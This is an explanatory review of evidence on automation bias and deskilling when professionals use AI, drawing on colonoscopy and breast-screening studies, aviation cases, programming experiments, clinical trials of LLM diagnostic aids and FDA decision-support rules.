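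It is less clear that fluency itself persuades people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that assured language conveys more confidence than an answer deserves, but found no study that tested whether this increases automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey offer some indirect support. They found that bias grows when people get no case-by-case information about confidence, and a chatbot that sounds equally sure of everything provides no such information. Explanations can also mislead. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, participants trusted an automated aid more after hearing why it might make errors, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

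### Where the evidence conflicts

Experiments have had mixed results on whether time pressure makes people defer more to machines. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) cites one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it. In the paper's own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. A time limit didn't make them abandon correct estimates for wrong AI ones more often, but when they did so under time pressure, their answers were further from the truth. Shaw and Nave found that wrong AI answers reduced accuracy with or without time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that the effect of time pressure depends on the task. It may matter, for instance, whether checking the machine's advice takes longer than doing the task without it.

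*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that many experiments used online workers, who knew little about the task and had little reason to try hard. Studies in which experts did tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none. The criticism of using online workers is fair for the emissions experiment, in which most of the figures that counted were also wrong. An employer would not keep a system that inaccurate. But three-quarters of the pilots in 1992 shut down the wrong engine, even though they were trained for engine fires.

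### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two ways of following wrong advice. In weak automation bias, a person follows the advice without consulting readily available evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person knows about that evidence and follows the advice anyway. An engineer who accepts the checking program's empty list of problems without calculating anything by hand may show weak bias. The engineer shows strong bias if they do the calculation, find an overloaded beam and still seal the drawings because the program found no problems.

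They regard weak bias as a form of negligence, and strong bias as giving up a judgment the person had a duty to make. Neither label applies to someone who had no practical chance to check, for example because of an unreasonable workload. In that case, whoever set up the job is at fault.

Skitka's later studies suggest that weak bias is more common. Students read about a failing aircraft engine and learned how reliable the computer and the gauges were. The computer recommended one action and the gauges indicated another. The students showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably not checked the gauges, rather than checked them and dismissed what they saw.

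Whether strong bias exists at all is more controversial. People who follow a machine against their own judgment may be unsure of that judgment, in which case deferring could be rational. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's abilities justify, however unsure the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. A scoring program rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows the program's data included too few people with such incomes, but follows its rating anyway.

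The reply works for the loan officer, but the experimental evidence is mixed. Jovchevski and colleagues count the pathology experiment as an example of strong bias because, in 38 of 560 estimates, experts replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one from the AI. However, the experts had made their own assessments at least two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them. In 29 other cases, following the AI corrected a mistake. A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues is more convincing. Participants first judged whether a stranger would cooperate in a game, based on that person's past choices, and some then received advice to cooperate. Among those who had thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

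### Why "trust it less" is a poor remedy

People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, often after seeing a machine fail. In a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, cited by Beck and colleagues, people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even though it outperformed humans. A reviewer might check too little for months, then find one embarrassing error and overrule correct answers for weeks.

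General distrust can make results worse when few answers are wrong. Suppose a trusting reviewer catches 30% of wrong answers and rejects 1% of right ones, while a sceptical reviewer catches 60% and rejects 5%. If 400 of 700 answers are wrong, the same proportion as in the emissions experiment, the trusting reviewer accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one 283 times, and the sceptic 175 times. If 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, the trusting reviewer makes 169 such mistakes and the sceptic 535.

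The sceptic could still be the better choice in the second case if a missed error is more than about 13 times as bad as a needless rejection. But the sceptic misses 40 of the 100 errors, and distrusting the whole system doesn't help to find them. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, which requires evidence about the particular case and enough time to look at it.

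## Do professionals lose the skills they need to check AI?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice people need for the work it leaves them. When designers automate what they know how to automate in a chemical plant, the operator monitors the automatic controls and takes over only when something goes wrong. The plant is then harder to run than usual, but the operator has had less practice than someone who runs it by hand every day. Even a former expert may no longer be proficient.

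Bainbridge expected knowledge to fade as well as manual skill. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run plants by hand and could rely on that experience, but their successors would have none. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

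A radiologist who checks AI could likewise lose the ability to read scans unaided, which is called deskilling. Radiologists who train with AI from the start may never acquire that ability, which Berzin and Topol call "never-skilling", according to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*. The loss may be harmless if nobody needs the skill any more. So far, there is stronger evidence that AI keeps people from learning than that it makes experts forget.

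### Have doctors become worse at colonoscopy?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI tools draw a box around suspected polyps on the screen.

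*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 that the same 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

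Other changes can distort a before-and-after comparison. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the two groups of patients a major concern. Zhou also notes that these doctors' detection rates were already low compared with the US target of 35%.

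Two other results make deskilling less certain. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before they started using it. Either they had declined so much that the AI couldn't make up the difference, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The fall was also largest in the clinics that started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average. Budzyń and two co-authors later described the study as "hypothesis-generating".

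A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the study covered more than 4,700 colonoscopies at a single centre, where doctors worked both with and without AI. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved even when the AI was off, while the rates of those who started lower did not change. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, and the research team included developers of the AI. Although the researchers had matched the patients, the group without AI had more invasive cancers (1.8% against 0.7%). In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team attributes this mainly to unmeasured differences between patients that remained after matching.

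*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that the researchers planned in advance. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven of the doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure tracks adenoma detection and doesn't need a laboratory, but it relies on the doctor's estimate of the polyp's size.

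| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only clear change was that less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Neither group did clearly better or worse after losing AI than before getting it. Six doctors ended with lower detection rates than they started with, five with higher rates and two with about the same.

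This trial can't rule out deskilling either. It had no comparison group that never used AI, and the less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of roughly five percentage points, almost as large as the one in Poland.

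Both results could also be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would not help a clinic that keeps its AI, because its doctors have to notice what the tool misses while they are using it.

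### Pilots and Air France 447

Pilots have supervised automation for decades, though the systems described here are not AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. According to Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks, although this is only a correlation.

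This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected manual skill to fade too. It is also bad news for people who check AI, because checking mostly requires the kind of thinking the pilots found difficult.

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) summarises the findings of the BEA, France's air accident investigators. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected while the captain was out of the cockpit, so two copilots had to fly by hand. They raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but they never recovered from the stall. The BEA's director said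 that "the situation was salvageable", according to The Irish Times' *Air France pilots who crashed lacked training, report finds*.

The crash fits Bainbridge's description closely. The automation worked until conditions became difficult, then left the flying to unprepared pilots. The crash is weak evidence that automation had eroded pilots' manual skills, though some critics of the industry saw it that way. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot had trained in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, so they probably never acquired this skill rather than losing it to the autopilot. The BEA report, quoted by FlightGlobal, attributes the excessive control inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection".

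### Programmers who learn with AI

Experiments on learning are easier to run than experiments on forgetting, because researchers can pick something that no participant knows yet. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

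The programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging (finding and explaining errors in code), which is the skill people most need when they check AI-written code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

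How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four programmers who had it write all their code averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% and were faster than most other AI users. But these groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more capable or curious programmers may have chosen better ones.

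More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so never-skilling can affect experts whose work changes, not only trainees.

One limitation is that the quiz came straight after the tasks. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment in which 55 students took a similar quiz twice. Students who used AI had submitted better code than those who didn't (scoring 89% against 69%), but they remembered less about it (41% against 53%). The gap in quiz scores was just as wide 48 hours later. Right after the session, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those with it.

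People may also try less hard after using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading experiment with 168 people. Those who had just lost access to AI solved 76% of the remaining problems, while those who never had it solved 89%. The first group also skipped more problems, so part of the gap could come from lost patience rather than lost skill.

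The only evidence over longer periods is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this wasn't true of users on the rosters of two elite contests. The paper attributes the difference to the skill needed to qualify for these contests, which screens out people who use AI instead of practising and admits those who use it to practise better. If so, an employer can't tell from work done with AI which kind of programmer someone is, but might be able to tell from a test without AI.

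### When losing a skill is harmless

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a harmless change they call "skill reallocation". If AI reliably points out polyps, doctors may spend less effort scanning every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need if the AI is unavailable, faulty or misleading.

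As an invented example, suppose a clinic performs 10,000 colonoscopies a year and its AI is out of service for 100 of them. If the doctors' unaided detection rate has dropped by six percentage points, they will miss adenomas in 6 more patients during the outages. If their rate with AI is three points higher than their old unaided rate, they will find adenomas in 297 more patients the rest of the year. The clinic should accept that trade. But the calculation depends on the rate with AI staying above the old one, and in Poland it was lower. It would also change if the AI began to perform badly on new equipment or different patients and the doctors no longer had the skill to notice.

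It is harder to say which skills programmers can safely lose. Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without* (2026) reported that they break problems into parts less and use debugging tools less when they work with AI. The paper doesn't settle whether breaking problems down still matters for someone who directs an AI. The case for keeping debugging skills is stronger as long as people are expected to check the code.

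Researchers would need different experiments to tell these possibilities apart. They could detect deskilling by testing experienced doctors without AI, giving AI to a random half of them, and retesting everyone unaided, both while that half still uses AI and some months after it stops. The other half would show how much skills change without AI. Researchers could detect never-skilling by randomly assigning trainees to learn with or without AI and testing them unaided after a year or more. If the AI group caught up after a few weeks of ordinary practice, AI would only have delayed their learning. Researchers would have to leave the AI on to find out whether a loss is harmless, planting some wrong answers in its output and seeing who catches them. People with weaker unaided skills might catch just as many.

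Such evidence is scarce partly because of how people collect data on AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage records cover many people but don't show what they are learning, while controlled experiments measure learning only on a small scale.

### Practice without AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Operators cannot use a simulator to rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

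Proposals for AI are similar. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. *The oversight paradox*, from the World Economic Forum, argues that institutions should require practice without AI instead of relying on individuals' good intentions. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that trainees might do clinical work without AI until they have basic competence. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes AI coding tools that help developers learn while they work.

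There is little direct evidence that scheduled practice preserves skill, but the Polish clinics came close to testing this by accident. After the AI arrived, the doctors still performed 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. That much unaided work didn't prevent the decline in their skills, if there was one. Without a decline, the study gives no reason to schedule practice. Okumura's doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and they kept their skills, but no group used AI all the time, so nobody knows whether alternating helped.

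Switching the AI off may not be enough to maintain doctors' skills, because a doctor who misses a polyp usually doesn't find out. Bainbridge held that people build this kind of knowledge only through use and feedback. A clinic could provide both by having doctors search recorded colonoscopies unaided and then showing them what colleagues and the AI had found. This would also avoid withholding a useful tool from patients. The aviation evidence suggests that professionals should practise diagnosis as well as routine handling. The Air France copilots needed practice in working out what was wrong after the autopilot disconnected at high altitude, which an hour of ordinary manual flying in good weather wouldn't have provided.

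## Do doctors decide better or worse with AI advice?

Doctors generally make better decisions with AI advice than without it, but wrong advice can make their decisions much worse, even if they have trained to spot it. On written cases, AI alone often scores higher than doctors who use it. Results with real patients are more mixed. AI has helped Swedish radiologists find more breast cancers, but it hasn't clearly helped patients in Nairobi clinics recover.

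### When the advice is wrong

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on large language models (LLMs), which answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically, so these physicians should have been hard to mislead.

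Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference sources, and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians, chosen at random, got ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians given the real recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of the physicians did, according to NEJM Clinician. The difference in average scores understates the effect of bad advice, because the flawed set included sound advice for three cases. If both groups did equally well on those, scores on the other three were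 about 23 percentage points lower in the group given flawed advice.

The course may still have helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that every participant had taken it, and that untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether a doctor is better off with no advice than with advice that is wrong half the time.

In an earlier experiment, described in the same review, Dratsch and colleagues found larger drops among radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating for 79.7% of mammograms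 when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the radiologists.

Experience gave more protection against wrong AI advice in a small simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty trainee radiologists read written descriptions of invented breast scans, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Trainees in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. More advanced trainees did almost equally well with both (90.7% and 89.3%). But the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, and the trainees didn't have to find the abnormality, whereas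 Dratsch's radiologists had to judge the images themselves.

A system can also mislead doctors by flagging nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers each interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. The study was very small and had an unusually high number of AI errors, but it suggests that doctors treat the absence of a mark as evidence that a scan is normal.

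### Mistakes by a working system

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, experts estimated tumour-cell percentages first alone and later with an AI's estimate on screen. The researchers used a working AI model and did not alter its errors. About half of its estimates were highly accurate, and the rest were often far off.

The AI made the experts' estimates of the share of tumour cells more accurate overall. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second limit. But when experts changed their answer on whether the share reached the 25% needed for a certain DNA test, they more often went from right to wrong than the reverse. Both results are possible because an estimate can improve without changing that answer, as when an expert moves from 60% to 50% and the truth is 45%.

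Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the pull of a piece of information on later judgments. Their statistical model predicts the final estimate mainly from the expert's own earlier estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's estimate, with a weight of 0.44. An expert who had said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up near 30%, above the 25% line. With the time limit, the weights were almost equal (0.50 and 0.48).

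Averaging two estimates is often sensible, since independent errors partly cancel out. But the experts also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, although not as far as towards its good ones. Those with more years of experience relied on the AI less.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

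In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.0 when they didn't. Their reading workload was also 44% lower with AI.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This is the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so it could easily be due to chance. The trial aimed to check that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and narrowly succeeded.

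Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

Some of the extra cancers may not have needed to be found so early. Each group had about 53,000 women, so radiologists with AI found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). MASAI didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

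MASAI is strong evidence for this way of organising screening, at least in Sweden and with this AI system. It is much weaker evidence of how a radiologist responds to a wrong mark from the AI, because the AI also determined how many people looked at each image. The trial compared whole programmes, so its totals don't show which cancers a radiologist would have found without help.

The concern about deskilling arose in colonoscopy, but AI also helps doctors there while they are using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was mostly in adenomas smaller than a centimetre, and the trial didn't follow patients to see who developed cancer.

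### Primary care in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with about three years of medical training. Its AI Consult tool, which runs on GPT-4o, checks the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it detects no problem and a yellow bell for advice the officer can choose to open. A red alert blocks the screen until the officer has read and acknowledged it.

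Penda arrived at this design by trial and error, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Officers had to click a button to consult the first version, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward.

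Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. But the tool also prompts officers to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. Seven of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

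In one case, a clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that she heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She said that on any other day the child "would have just gone home," but she credits an AI tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed.

A later randomised trial, mentioned earlier, found that AI advice improved notes but did not clearly change how often treatment failed. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 Penda officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

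These raw figures are slightly misleading because the two groups had a different mix of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore have helped a little, but a large benefit is unlikely. Treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement. The researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

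Officers also ignored a lot of good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 28% of cases. Under-reliance was a bigger problem than automation bias in these clinics.

### AI alone against doctors with AI

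Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) started this debate. In late 2023, fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The physicians may have gained so little because they wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but Goh and colleagues didn't measure this. In a later trial by Goh's team, on treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but they took longer and, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), did no better than GPT-4 alone.

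*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the 2023 cases and scoring with a customised GPT-4. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case. The system then listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. This time doctors clearly did better with the AI, and the AI alone scored only slightly higher on average than they did.

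Everett and colleagues credit their design, because GPT-4 alone had scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but the two trials also had different doctors. Almost all of those in Everett's trial were internal medicine specialists, and more than a third used generative AI at least weekly. Among doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it, but fell in 12.

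A third trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, used difficult kidney cases. Doctors with AI were more likely to have the right diagnosis among their top three. The doctors without AI had no reference sources, which probably made the AI look more useful. GPT-5 alone did much better than either group.

| Cases | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
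|---|---|---|---|
| General cases, ordinary GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Same cases, customised GPT-4, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Same cases, customised GPT-4, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Kidney cases | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

(The first row gives medians, the next two give averages, and the last gives the share of cases with the right diagnosis in the top three.)

The pattern held with a stronger model. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; extended in 2026) gave 101 US physicians questions based on real requests for a specialist's advice. The physicians wrote better plans with access to GPT-5.4, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out its good suggestions. If they had added everything it suggested to their own plans, the combined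 plans would have outscored both their actual answers and GPT-5.4's, because the physicians knew things that the AI had missed.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader was very strict about omissions and often penalised plans for steps they implied but didn't state. A doctor writing to a colleague may leave out such steps because they are obvious. AI systems also made serious mistakes, which could have caused severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% if nothing had been done. Most of these mistakes were omissions, which are easy to overlook in an otherwise correct answer.

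Doctors can also fail to benefit from AI that reads images. According to the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar's team found that an AI model outperformed 78% of 227 radiologists on one measure of accuracy in reading chest X-rays. Giving the radiologists its output didn't make them more accurate on average, because they gave it too little weight.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how often the advice is wrong. In Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which would give the very experienced readers an overall accuracy of about 71%. If they reacted the same way to a system that was wrong 2% of the time, they would be almost 82% accurate. Whether that is an improvement depends on their accuracy without AI, which these figures don't include. If they were 75% accurate alone, the AI would help as long as it was wrong less than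 about a fifth of the time.

This calculation probably makes the more accurate system look better than it is, because people check less when errors are rare. Studies that plant errors show that wrong advice causes bad decisions and how much harm each error does, but they can't show how often this happens in a hospital. A trial where the AI's errors occur naturally, like MASAI, measures the overall result, but that result can hide the patients the AI harmed among the larger number it helped.

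Error rates in ordinary use aren't always low, either. The Epic Sepsis Model was in use at hundreds of US hospitals before anyone independently tested it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw one alert at a time had no good way to notice how often the model was wrong.

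Another problem with written cases is that somebody has already talked to the patient, examined them and decided which facts to write down, so "AI alone" in these trials means AI after a person has done part of the job. This is also true of some studies of real patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed physicians at diagnosis, including in real emergency-room cases. The model worked only from text, while a doctor at the bedside can also see that a patient is grey and sweating.

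Written cases have a known right answer, so a few dozen doctors are enough to reveal a difference in reasoning. Clinical trials can show whether patients benefit, which written cases can't, but many patients get better whatever the doctor decides, and a better decision often makes no visible difference within two weeks.

Doctors may also respond differently to advice when they are seeing a real patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, looked for signs that doctors were copying the AI's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors with the chatbot from the notes of doctors without it. This suggests that doctors weren't simply copying, but it could also mean that the AI had little influence on their decisions. The trial didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, so it can't show what doctors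 would have done with a dangerous suggestion.

The type of task also matters. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that AI helps more with images because a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. This explanation fits MASAI and Goh's 2024 trial, but not the two 2026 trials in which AI improved diagnosis of written cases, or the chest X-ray study in which it didn't help. Whether the AI points to evidence or supplies a conclusion may matter more. The radiologists in Dratsch's study were also reading images, but they got a finished rating with no marked spot to check.

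## What safeguards does medicine use?

Most of medicine's safeguards against bad AI advice rely on a clinician to check it, but few measure whether clinicians do. Regulators decide which tools need evidence before sale, hospitals decide which to install, and a clinician decides what to do for the patient. In the United States, an insurer may then use its own AI when deciding whether to pay. Utah, however, is testing software that would renew some prescriptions before any doctor has looked at them.

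### Before a tool reaches the hospital

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and it treats some software as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted certain decision support, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29. It explains that software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

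1. It doesn't process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

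Software that marks mammograms fails the first criterion, so it is a device. A program that reads a patient's record and lists treatments for heart failure could meet all four, and its maker could then sell it without showing the FDA any evidence that it works.

Small differences can determine whether the FDA regulates a program. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from their weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it.

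A program that gives one specific answer would normally fail the third criterion. But the FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. The National Law Review points out that the FDA hasn't explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. Doctors are often supposed to make that judgment themselves. Parasuraman and Manzey found more automation bias when a system recommends a specific action, so these programs need checking more than most.

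The FDA warns that automation bias can cause errors of commission and omission, and says the bias grows in urgent situations because people have no time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion. The FDA cites only one paper, from 2004, for the claim about urgency, and later experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. The rule is still sensible, because a doctor with ten seconds can't review the basis for a recommendation, whether or not time pressure increases automation bias.

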